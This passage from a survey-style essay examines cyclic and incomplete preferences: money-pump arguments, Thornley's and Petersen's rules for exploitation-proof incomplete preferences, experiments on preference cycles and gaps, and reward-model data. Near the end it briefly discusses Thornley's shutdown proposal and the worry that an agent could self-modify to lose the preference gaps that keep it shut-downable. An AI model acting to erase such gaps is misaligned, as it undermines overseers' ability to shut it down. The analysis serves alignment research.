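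Average win rates also don't measure how much better one response is, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Suppose one policy's responses always score 0, while another's score −0.5 nine times in ten and 10 the rest of the time. The second policy has the higher average score, 0.55, but wins only 44 per cent of comparisons. Munos and colleagues use such disagreements to argue against maximising scores. The same example can support maximising scores if the rare responses are that valuable, so a designer has to decide whether the strength of a preference should count.

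### Objections to depending on the available options

The best option can depend on which others are available. Without trip B, the lottery always picks C, because C beats A. Without C it always picks A, and without A it always picks B. But a reward gives each trip a number that does not change when another trip becomes unavailable.

Any rule that follows the majority between two options has this problem when preferences form a cycle. Whichever of the three trips it chooses, it rejects that trip when the only alternative is the one the majority prefers to it. The dependence is limited, though, because the lottery remains a von Neumann winner when options it never picks are removed, since it then has fewer conditions to meet. Bradley–Terry scores also depend on the other options, through the comparisons in the training data, although this is harder to see once the engineer has fixed the scores.

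### Whether a cycle is an error to correct

A defender of scores may say that a cycle results from a mistake, so an agent should not act on it, and that the dispatcher could correct the mistake by reviewing her answers. If she withdraws her preference for C over A, her ranking is A, B, C, which a score can represent.

Some apparent violations come from beliefs instead of preferences. Hazen and Bordley (1991) show that someone who maximises expected utility can act as if she had SSB utility if she treats the possible consequences as evidence about how likely events are. For example, a very large prize might make her suspect that it is hard to win. As with judgements of short clips, an engineer could then mistake her beliefs for her goals.

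When a population's preferences are non-transitive, there may be no mistake to correct. If three equally large groups rank the trips A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two thirds of the people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is transitive, and asking everyone again would produce the same majorities.

But disagreement of this kind cannot explain every cycle. A person with a transitive ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. If everyone's ranking were transitive, the three shares could add up to at most 2, but in the delivery company's example they add up to 2.3. If every resident judged all three pairs, at least 30 per cent of them must have given circular answers, either from carelessness or because they really judge the trips that way.

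## Whether an agent that violates completeness or transitivity can be exploited

The usual objection to preferences with cycles or gaps is that a trader could exploit anyone who has them. If every agent without a utility function could be exploited, any competent agent would need one, even if its designer doubted the individual axioms.

### The money pump against cycles

The money-pump argument goes back to a story that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955 and credited to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A dean can offer a candidate a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate goes by prestige when two salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart. She therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to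 full. The dean lets her swap her contract for one she prefers, at $20 a swap. After three swaps she holds the contract she started with and has lost $60.

The term "money pump" dates from 1965. Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 story was meant to show exploitation. It may have been meant to show that the candidate would regret any choice among the three posts.

The dispatcher's cycle, which comes from switching between safety and speed, has the same structure. She prefers Road to Park, Park to Canal, and Canal to Road. Suppose each route needs a permit, she holds the one for Road, and a trader makes three offers in a row:

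- Canal in exchange for Road
- Park in exchange for Canal
- Road in exchange for Park and a fee of $1

If she accepts each offer because she prefers what it gives her, she ends up with Road and one dollar less. This assumes the fee is small enough that she still prefers Road with the fee to Park, which seems safe because someone who strictly prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay at least a little for it.

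This dispatcher is myopic, meaning she treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with Road after paying the fee. She prefers Canal to that, so she would refuse the second offer. She therefore makes only the first trade, which is free and gets her Canal, which she prefers to Road. Gustafsson accepts this reply, which he traces to Frederic Schick in 1986, because a trader who knows more than his customer can exploit her even if her preferences are faultless.

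### Pumps that work despite foresight

Foresight does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences from every series of offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, note that philosophers had challenged the claim that foresight prevents exploitation two decades earlier.

One method is to make three offers in total, repeating an offer if she refuses it. If she reasons backwards from the last offer, she accepts all three and pays the fee. But this prediction assumes she would choose well even after a mistake. If she expected to blunder after accepting the first offer and end up with Canal, she would do better to refuse it and end up with Park. Accepting would then be a mistake, and it is unclear why she should trust her judgement after making one.

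Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem by asking for the fee first:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Road with a $1 fee | She gets the second offer |
| Second | Park | She gets the third offer |
| Third | Canal | She keeps Road for free |

At the third offer, she would take Canal. The second offer is therefore a choice between Park and Canal, and she would take Park. The first offer is then a choice between Road with the one-dollar fee and Park, so she pays the fee. She does this knowing from the start that she could keep Road for free by refusing every offer.

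Each choice she should make if she looks ahead ends the series, so the argument does not depend on what she would do after a mistake. If small payments do not change her preferences, the trader can add rounds and charge her over a million dollars.

One might object that paying was sensible, because she couldn't count on herself to refuse the later offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* agrees that it was, given her preferences, but faults those preferences, because their cycle is the reason she couldn't count on herself.

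### Sticking to a plan

A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out. If the dispatcher resolves to refuse all three offers, she keeps Road for free. But at the third offer she has to refuse Canal, although she prefers it to Road and no further trades will follow.

*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects resolute choice by appealing to decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. By the third offer, the options that made the plan attractive are no longer available. If the dispatcher instead changes her preferences so that she no longer wants Canal, she avoids the money pump, but this suggests something was wrong with her old preferences.

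She could also say that she dislikes being exploited, so "Road with a fee, when I could have had it for free" is a worse outcome than plain "Road with a fee". Gustafsson objects that the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. He also points out that if people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices could violate an axiom.

These objections apply less clearly to an agent trained by self-play over whole trajectories, which compares its result with those of a competing policy instead of with the options still open to it. Suppose it has the dispatcher's preferences and faces the Upfront Money Pump. A von Neumann winner over the possible results gives Road, Park and Canal a probability of one third each and Road with the fee zero. Road with the fee would win only a third of the time against this mixture, since it beats Park but loses to Road and Canal.

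At the third offer, Road and Canal each win half the time against the mixture, so an agent that planned to keep Road has no reason to change its mind. But if it began to compare only the two remaining options, it would take Canal, and the trader could exploit it again. Whether an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited therefore depends on both its preferences and how it uses them.

### The money pump against gaps

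Now suppose that the dispatcher's preferences contain no cycle, but she cannot rank Road against Park, even after the repair that makes Road six seconds faster. She holds a permit for the repaired Road (A). The trader offers to exchange it for Park (B), and then to exchange Park for the old Road (A−). She prefers neither A to B nor B to A−, so she may accept both trades and end up with the old Road, although she could have kept the repaired one.

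Unlike the cyclic dispatcher, she has no preference for making either trade, so she could refuse both without giving up anything she prefers. Intransitive indifference leaves an agent more exposed, because a cent is enough to break a tie but need not persuade anyone to swap two incomparable options. Suppose someone prefers coffee with three lumps of sugar to coffee with one, but is indifferent between three and two and between two and one. If she is myopic, a trader can pay her a cent to go from three lumps to two and another to go from two to one. She ends up worse off if two cents don't make up for the difference in taste.

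A cautious dispatcher would not swap the repaired Road for Park in the first place. The swap cannot lead to anything she prefers to the repaired Road, but it might lead to something worse. *Money-Pump Arguments* turns this reasoning into a rule, precautionary backward induction. By this rule, it is irrational to take an option that might leave her with something worse than the alternative would, if the alternative carries no such risk in return. Gustafsson then constructs a pump that uses this caution against her. She starts with Road, which she cannot rank against Park whether or not either comes with a small fee:

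| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Road with a $1 fee | She gets the second offer |
| Second | Road with a $2 fee | She gets the third offer |
| Third | Park | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Park with a $1 fee | She keeps Road for free |

At the fourth offer, she might choose either option. Refusing the third therefore risks Park with a fee, which is worse than Park, and cannot get her anything she prefers to Park. So she would accept Park. At the second offer, she cannot rank Road with a $2 fee against Park, so she might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a $2 fee instead of a $1 fee, and again cannot get her anything she prefers. So she pays the $1 fee, although she could have kept Road for free.

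The result also matters for the other axioms. Gustafsson notes that his argument for full transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. If the money pump against preferential gaps fails, his defence of expected utility lacks support for completeness, which all these arguments assume. His argument against strict cycles is unaffected because it does not assume completeness.

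### An agent that remembers what it turned down

Thornley, whose shutdown proposal relies on gaps, argues that an agent can avoid these pumps with a simple policy of never settling on an option worse than one it turned down earlier. After giving up the repaired Road for Park, the dispatcher would refuse the old Road and keep Park. Thornley restates the policy in a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

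This policy never forces a foresighted agent with transitive strict preferences to act against those preferences. Suppose the dispatcher turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the policy rules out B because it is worse than A. The policy would conflict with her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Since she knew all the offers in advance, she would not have turned down A when both remaining options were worse.

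Thornley's more general version, the Caprice Rule, also covers future offers. It forbids a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the rest. In the four-offer pump, every route available with a fee is also available without one, so a dispatcher who follows the rule ends up with either Road or Park and pays nothing.

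The policy requires memory. When the dispatcher chooses between Park and the old Road, she may take either, unless she has already turned down the repaired Road, in which case she must take Park. In reinforcement learning, the state therefore has to include the options the agent refused, or at least the best of them.

It also means that the policy violates decision-tree separability. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a similar idea, the Conservative Approach, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson grants that his pump against gaps would fail if rationality required this, but he does not see why it would be irrational to abandon a plan that the agent has no preference for continuing. At the fourth offer, for example, Park with a fee is no worse than Road, and the chance to get Park for free has passed.

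This objection is reasonable if the question is what rationality forbids. It matters less to someone who wants to build an agent that cannot be exploited, because the agent only has to follow the policy, even if departing from it would not be irrational. The agent also gives up nothing by its own standards when it follows the policy. An agent with a strict cycle cannot protect itself this way, because to keep Road it must refuse something it prefers at the third offer of the Upfront Money Pump.

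### Whether the agent would fill its gaps

An agent with incomplete preferences could be safe from exploitation and still have a reason to complete them. John Wentworth argued that a group of agents, each with a utility function and the power to veto trades, cannot be exploited even though the group has no utility function of its own. He and David Lorell later argued that such a group would gain by completing its preferences.

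In Wentworth and Lorell's example, two people share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with the other two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom even if two swaps, through anchovy, would get them to pepperoni.

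Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. Suppose the pair start with mushroom 20 per cent of the time and anchovy 80 per cent of the time. They get a single offer, anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. John gives up his veto completely, and David gives up his a quarter of the time. They end up with anchovy 80 per cent of the time, as before, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20 per cent. David's average utility rises from 2.6 to 2.8 and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

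The contract is possible whenever one option is better than another and a third is incomparable with both. Here, the repaired Road is better than the old Road, and Park is incomparable with either. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to commit to more complete ones. They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version. They also acknowledge that their agents look ahead when they sign the contract but are myopic when they trade.

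Thornley replies mainly to this last point, arguing that an agent that looks ahead when it trades gains nothing from a contract, because the Caprice Rule already gets it from mushroom to pepperoni. A myopic agent doesn't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change. The argument works only if someone with foresight, such as a designer, sets the preferences of a myopic agent.

Even then, filling the gap need not help. Suppose a myopic robot chooses between Road and Park. In half of all cases, choosing Park would later allow it to get a better version of Road. In the other half, choosing Road would later allow it to get a better version of Park. If the robot picks Road with probability p, it misses the better result with probability

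0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

The designer cannot fix this by changing p. If the first kind of case occurs 60 per cent of the time, a robot that always picks Park still misses out the other 40 per cent of the time, and only foresight can bring that to zero.

Wentworth replied that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley suggests treating an uncertain trade as a gamble. Suppose the dispatcher has the old Road and can swap it for Park, with an even chance that she can then swap Park for the repaired Road. She would make the second swap if she could, so the first gives her an even chance of ending up with the repaired Road or Park. With crossings worth between one and three minutes, this gamble has a lower expected return than the old Road at one extreme (10.05 against 11) and a higher one at the other (6.05 against 5). She therefore cannot rank the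 two, and the Caprice Rule allows either.

It is tempting to insist that she must swap, because the result might be better than the old Road and cannot be worse. But treating "incomparable" as "not worse" leads to a cycle. Suppose the robot's route depends on the weather:

| Plan | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaired Road | Old Road | Park |
| 2 | Old Road | Park | Repaired Road |
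| 3 | Park | Repaired Road | Old Road |

Plan 1 is better than plan 2 in dry weather, plan 2 is better than plan 3 in snow, and plan 3 is better than plan 1 in rain. In any other weather, the two plans in each pair are incomparable. The principle therefore ranks the plans in a cycle, even if all three kinds of weather are equally likely and each plan leads to each route with the same probability.

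Wentworth and Lorell's argument also concerns gains that an agent misses, whereas Gustafsson's pumps make an agent pay for something it could have kept. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats only such payments as a sign of irrationality, because an endless series of offers can make anyone miss a gain. Suppose a trader keeps offering a customer more money, but takes it all back and charges a fee if she never stops accepting. Whenever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later, even if her preferences are complete and transitive. The example does not excuse missing a gain in a short series of trades, but it shows that a missed gain alone does not prove that someone's preferences are at fault.

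### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains. He assumes that no chain of "at least as good as" judgements leads back to its start if it contains a strict preference. This assumption doesn't require the preferences to be transitive. For finitely many options, a compatible utility function exists exactly when this condition holds.

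Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable among those still available, then picks any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that, without chance events, an agent that follows the rule always ends up with an option that was acceptable at the start. This holds whether the agent picks a plan and reconsiders at each step or reasons backwards from the last choice. The results extend to chance events, but if the agent does not reason backwards, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For a resolute agent, the result follows directly because it sticks to its original plan.

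The remaining worry is that the agent comes to act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth argues that this happens at the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that from then on it behaves like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. He adds that for someone who wants to be able to shut the agent down, its actual behaviour matters more than which other plans it would have accepted.

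Petersen replies that a choice does not reveal a preference. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may walk towards the hay. An observer who sees this can predict where it will end up, but next time it might walk towards the water. This answer is convincing if the observer can watch many separate decisions. Suppose the dispatcher sometimes picks Park and sometimes picks Road, both before and after Road is repaired, but always picks the repaired Road over the old one. By the small-improvement argument, no utility function can explain this pattern as ties. But an observer can always find a utility function that fits a single run, so Wentworth is right that the gap may not be visible in one.

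The agent may also be offered options it did not know about. Suppose the dispatcher turns down the repaired Road for Park, and someone then unexpectedly offers her the old Road. The rule requires her to keep Park, as if she preferred it. Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. He sorts the options into classes so that two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class. However many choices the agent faces, the number of options between which it can choose arbitrarily never falls below the number of classes.

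Options cannot always be sorted into such classes. The dispatcher's routes cannot, because she can compare Market with both Road and Park but cannot compare Road with Park. The limit suits Thornley's proposal better, because the trajectories of each length form one class in it.

A separate problem for that proposal is that an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps. If it changes itself so that it always picks Park over Road, it will never choose anything worse by its present preferences. Thornley acknowledged this in his exchange with Wentworth and Lorell and had not found a solution. An agent that does not mind losing its gaps could lose them during further training or when it modifies itself, even if no trader can exploit them.

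### From rationality to predictions about AI

Gustafsson's arguments concern what rationality requires. The claim that advanced AI systems will have utility functions is a prediction, and defending it also requires showing that the systems will face the relevant trades, learn to avoid the losses, and do so by acquiring complete and transitive preferences. The expected-utility theorem does not supply these premises, because it is not about trades or losses.

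The last step is weakest for completeness, because an agent with memory can avoid the losses while its preferences remain incomplete. The prediction is more plausible for strict cycles. An AI system that buys and sells on someone's behalf may meet traders who look for cycles in its preferences, and its owner would want to remove any that the traders found. But a delivery robot that nobody can trade with might keep a cycle indefinitely, since training penalises only the losses that occur during training.

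Training could also produce complete preferences for reasons unrelated to exploitation. Thornley concedes that a designer with foresight could give a myopic agent complete preferences, and that gradient descent, the standard training method, might make such preferences hard to avoid. An agent that learns to maximise a single reward perfectly will act on a complete ranking even if it never meets a trader who could exploit it.

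The risk of exploitation therefore gives a designer a good reason to avoid strict cycles in an agent that judges each choice only by the options still open. It doesn't settle whether she should fill a gap in the agent's preferences, because a robot that values a crossing at exactly two minutes is safe from money pumps, and so is one that leaves Road and Park unranked and remembers what it has turned down.

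## Whether one person's preferences really cycle or have gaps

A person's judgements of an agent's behaviour may contain cycles and gaps if her own preferences do. Psychologists have looked for cycles since the 1950s, mostly by asking volunteers to choose between small gambles. Experiments on gaps are fewer and more recent.

### Tversky's five gambles

The early experiments found no significant cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, argued that such cycles are hard to find without a theory of where to look, and designed five gambles to provoke one:

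| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. He expected the same people to take the better chance when choosing between a and e, where the difference is easy to see. Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder, and the dispatcher's rule for safety and speed is another example.

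Eighteen Harvard students attended a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who preferred the larger prize in most neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, they chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times. Other gambles came in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. They had to choose one gamble each time, even if they had no preference.

One participant chose a over b in 75 per cent of trials, b over c in 85 per cent, c over d in 80 per cent and d over e in 85 per cent, but also chose e over a in 85 per cent. Six of the eight participants had majority preferences that formed a cycle. All the cycles ran in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random choices would produce cycles in both directions equally often. In interviews afterwards, the participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

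Tversky also asked 36 students to choose between imaginary college applicants, whose profiles ranked them on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He kept 15 of the students and gave them new profiles, spaced to match the differences in ability they had seemed to ignore. About 31 per cent of their triples of choices formed cycles, compared with the 20 per cent he would expect from transitive majority preferences and random variation. One student who saw his own cycles thought he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the rule, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

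These experiments show that suitable options can produce repeated cycles, which is all Tversky set out to test, but not how common cycles are, because he selected participants by their answers to a preliminary test. When he gave that test to 36 new students, 13 met the criterion, and only six met it for gambles whose chances of winning were twice as far apart.

A person can also have cyclic preferences without ignoring any difference. In Tversky's additive difference model, she compares two options one attribute at a time, weighs each difference and adds up the results:

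A ≻ B exactly when φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + φ₂(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + … > 0

Here uᵢ is the value of an option on attribute i, and φᵢ determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. Suppose the dispatcher squares differences in time, so that two minutes count as 4 and four minutes as 16, and counts each crossing as 5. Canal then beats Road by 5 to 4, Park beats Canal by 5 to 4, and Road beats Park by 16 to 10. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, preferences of this kind are transitive if and only if every φᵢ is linear. When every φᵢ is linear, each option has its own score, and the comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores.

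### A cycle from changing rankings

People often choose differently when they face the same choice again. Tversky therefore said that a participant preferred A to B if she chose A more than half the time. Let P(A, B) be the probability that she chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½

A person can violate this condition even if her preferences are transitive at every moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who offers his professor a choice of two meeting places. She always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day:

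| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

The same three rankings produced a majority cycle among three equal groups of people. If the student offers each pair equally often on all three days, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. P(A, C) is therefore 1/3, which violates weak stochastic transitivity even though she ranks the places by distance every time.

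Any mixture of rankings must meet a different condition, the triangle inequality:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

The inequality P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1 must hold however the three options are labelled. As in a population of people with transitive rankings, P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(C, A) add up to at most 2, and replacing P(C, A) with 1 − P(A, C) gives the inequality. The professor's choices are exactly at this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

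Suppose someone picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. These choices meet weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. With forced choices and up to five options, some mixture of rankings does produce the observed probabilities if every triple meets the triangle inequality.

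An engineer who wants to learn a reward cannot fit the professor's majority cycle using a Bradley–Terry model with fixed scores. If the engineer includes the day in the state, a separate score for each place on each day represents her preferences perfectly. Adding context would not help with a person whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment.

### The dispute over Tversky's result

Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality. Six of the eight participants violated it, but chance could plausibly explain the violations of all but one. The participant who chose e over a in 85 per cent of trials violated six of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles. None of these violations exceeded 0.15, and together they were not statistically significant.

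Tests of weak stochastic transitivity give a similar result. Tversky had reported significant violations for five participants, but in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong distribution for his test. With the correct one, only one violation was significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without selecting them by their answers. Each student saw three sets of five gambles and chose 20 times between the two gambles in every pair within a set. One set was Tversky's with prizes in 2007 dollars, one had equal expected values, and one offered goods such as film rentals and coffee. Only two of the 54 sets of answers violated the triangle inequality significantly, and both came from the same student. At the 5 per cent level, chance could produce that many. The researchers also simulated answers from 1,000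 sets of probabilities that violate the inequality, and their test detected about 77 per cent of the violations.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but objected to the test. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time, and reverses all three preferences the rest of the time. Each preference in the first cycle has a probability of 2/3, just as for the professor. Her choices satisfy the triangle inequality, although her preferences form a cycle at every moment. Violating the inequality therefore rules out a mixture of rankings, but satisfying it is not enough to confirm one. To tell this person from the professor, an experimenter has to ask about all three pairs in each round of questions and record which answers occur together.

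When Birnbaum looked at the 18 students' answers this way, he found one possible true cycle. In 12 of 20 rounds, one student preferred the larger prize in three neighbouring pairs but the better chance when choosing between the two ends of that chain, which completed a cycle of four gambles. If the student had drawn a new ranking for each answer, the cycle would have had a probability of at most (3/4)⁴, or about 32 per cent, in each round. Twelve or more such rounds would have had a probability of only 0.8 per cent. But there are five ways to choose four gambles out of five, so Birnbaum does not rule out chance. The triangle-inequality test had found no significant violation for this student.

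That calculation and the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used both assume that answers are independent. Birnbaum doubted this because, for 15 of the 18 students, rounds close together resembled each other more than rounds far apart. Preferences that drift during an experiment would have this effect. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013) objected to tests of independence that Birnbaum published in 2012. It argued that the tests' false-alarm rate was unknown and that the results did not replicate within the same participant.

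### Separating errors from true cycles

The true-and-error model assumes that a person has fixed preferences during a round of questions but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, estimate each question's error rate, e, by asking it twice. A person gives different answers if she makes a mistake exactly once, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If 18 per cent of answers change, the error rate is 10 per cent.

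This makes it possible to distinguish cyclic preferences from mistakes. Suppose a person truly ranks A above B and B above C, and makes a mistake on each question 10 per cent of the time. Her answers form a cycle in 9 per cent of rounds, but she gives the same cycle in two successive rounds less than 1 per cent of the time. A person with the same error rate whose true preferences form a cycle repeats it in both rounds about 53 per cent of the time, because this requires six answers without a mistake. The model allows different people to have different preferences, and does not assume that any of them are transitive.

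In one of Birnbaum and Gutierrez's conditions, 327 people chose between versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times as large. By the model's estimate, only 1 per cent of them had truly cyclic preferences for one triple of gambles. Of the 183 people who changed at most one of their ten answers when asked again, 141 had the same ranking of all five gambles and 17 had the reverse. Cycles were slightly more common when people saw the chances only as pictures of discs, as in Tversky's experiment. Birnbaum suspects that some discs looked identical to them, in which case those cycles would come from failing to see the difference between the chances.

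Birnbaum and Gutierrez also found that most people do not follow a lexicographic semiorder, the rule Tversky had in mind. They offered a choice between a gamble that pays $4.25 or $3.25 and one that pays $7.25 or $1.25. When the larger amount had a 5 per cent chance in both gambles, an estimated 95 per cent of people preferred the first. When it had a 95 per cent chance in both, only an estimated 7 per cent did. A person who follows Tversky's rule ignores a probability that is the same in both gambles, so she would make the same choice each time.

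Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, used the same method to test two other theories that predict cycles. Few people repeated a cycle, and the results were consistent with everyone being transitive. By contrast, Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, found from six replications of Tversky's task that a simplified additive difference model fits most people's choices well, and that many of these choices violate weak stochastic transitivity as the model predicts. But a person whose ranking changes can also produce such violations, so they are weaker evidence of true cycles than repeated cycles are.

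The best evidence of true cycles comes from an experiment that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna published in 2018. They gave 100 people 11 triples of gambles and asked about each pair twice. In one triple, each gamble pays one of three equally likely amounts in pounds:

| Gamble | Possible amounts |
|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 |

If the draws are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the more likely winner would therefore have cyclic preferences. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found that many people had the opposite cycle, with Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Of the 100 participants, 59 gave these answers the first time, 39 the second time and 26 both times. Birnbaum used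 the model to estimate that 51 per cent truly had this cycle (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 62 per cent). The estimates for two other triples were 34 and 38 per cent, and the average over all 11 triples was 18 per cent.

These figures are uncertain because the model fitted the answers to this triple poorly, and because participants had to rank the three gambles between the two rounds, which may have changed their preferences. Even so, transitive preferences explain the answers poorly. If each person had drawn a new ranking for every answer, at most (2/3)³ of them, or about 30 per cent, would be expected to give this cycle in the first round, far fewer than the 59 who did. If they had kept one ranking for the whole round, only mistakes could have produced a cycle, and the model fitted significantly worse when Birnbaum excluded cyclic preferences. True cycles therefore seem rare for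 Tversky's gambles but common for some others.

### Experiments on gaps

A forced choice cannot reveal a gap. If an undecided person picks at random from each pair of three options, her answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues think it unrealistic to rule out indifference and lack of preference when gambles involve difficult trade-offs, and they recommend that experimenters stop forcing a choice. But an answer such as "no preference" could mean either a tie or a gap.

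Varying an amount of money can distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. Suppose a person compares a gamble with a sure payment that increases from £5 to £11 in small steps. By the small-improvement argument, she can be indifferent at no more than one of these payments. If she is undecided at every payment from £6 to £10, her preferences therefore have a gap.

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people pay a small fee to postpone a choice. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because she finds both options equally good, but an undecided person may pay for more time. In 2006, the two economists reported that preferences were significantly incomplete by this test. However, paying for a delay shows only that someone has not yet decided. The dispatcher, for example, might pay to wait for tomorrow's accident figures.

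Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl instead let people leave the decision to a random device. Participants made several choices between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, with the known odds better in some choices than in others. Someone who randomises only when indifferent should do so in at most one of these choices, but many participants did so in several. A gap in their preferences could explain this, but so could a complete ranking that puts the random mixture above either gamble. For example, a person who dislikes unknown odds may see randomising as a hedge against them.

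An experimenter can also add a small bonus to one of the options. Suppose a person chooses a gamble over £8 half the time, and still does so about half the time when the payment rises to £8.05. She may be undecided, or she may be close to indifferent and choose with a lot of random error. Asking her to choose between £8.05 and £8 helps to distinguish these explanations. If she always takes £8.05, she notices and values the extra five pence, and a model in which errors depend only on the difference in value, such as Bradley–Terry, cannot explain both results. Errors could still be more frequent when options are harder to compare, so the test is most convincing when larger bonuses also leave her choices unchanged.

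Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let participants say they could not rank two gambles, and based payments on preferences estimated from the participants' rankings. About 40 per cent of participants said this at least once, though not often. Gaps were about as common when the odds were known as when they were not, so they seem to come more from unclear tastes than from uncertainty about the odds. Participants who had to choose gave less consistent answers. Letting people report gaps provides more direct evidence of them than a fee or a random device can, but some people may say they cannot rank two gambles to avoid the effort of comparing them.

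### From gambles to long behaviours

Gambles are easy to study because each has only a prize and a probability, and experimenters can repeat them many times. Two robot trips can differ in duration, crossings, how close the robot came to pedestrians and the condition of the parcel. Tversky's theorem suggests that cycles could be at least as common for trips, because with three or more attributes any non-linear weighing of differences produces a cycle somewhere among the possible options, though it does not show that people often meet those options. Gaps also seem likely to be more common for trips. A person who is unsure about two gambles can fall back on their expected values, but she has no comparable way to decide how many minutes a near miss is worth.

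The way options are presented may affect people's preferences as much as the options themselves. Tversky expected people to give each option an overall score when they see the options one after another, and to compare them attribute by attribute when they see one attribute at a time. If he is right, people who watch two complete recordings in turn will produce fewer cycles than people who read a table of times and crossings. His experiments did not test this, and none of the experiments on gambles used recordings of behaviour.

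Small changes can also add up over long behaviours. Tversky describes a customer who starts with a $2,089 car and accepts one accessory after another because each seems cheap compared with the price of the car. The car ends up costing $2,593, and the customer would now prefer the basic model. A dispatcher who compares trips that differ by one short detour could approve every detour and still reject the trip that contains them all.

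## Cycles and missing judgements in the data that train reward models

Engineers usually learn a reward from individual comparisons pooled from many raters, some of them now language models, rather than from one person's considered preferences. If a rater can't judge between two options and has no way to say so, the data won't record that. The pooled data can also contain a cycle even if every rater ranks the options consistently.

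### What a rater can answer

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons of short clips. Raters could mark two clips as incomparable, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data. Drago and colleagues describe this as a common workaround, which treats the missing preference as a lapse by the rater.

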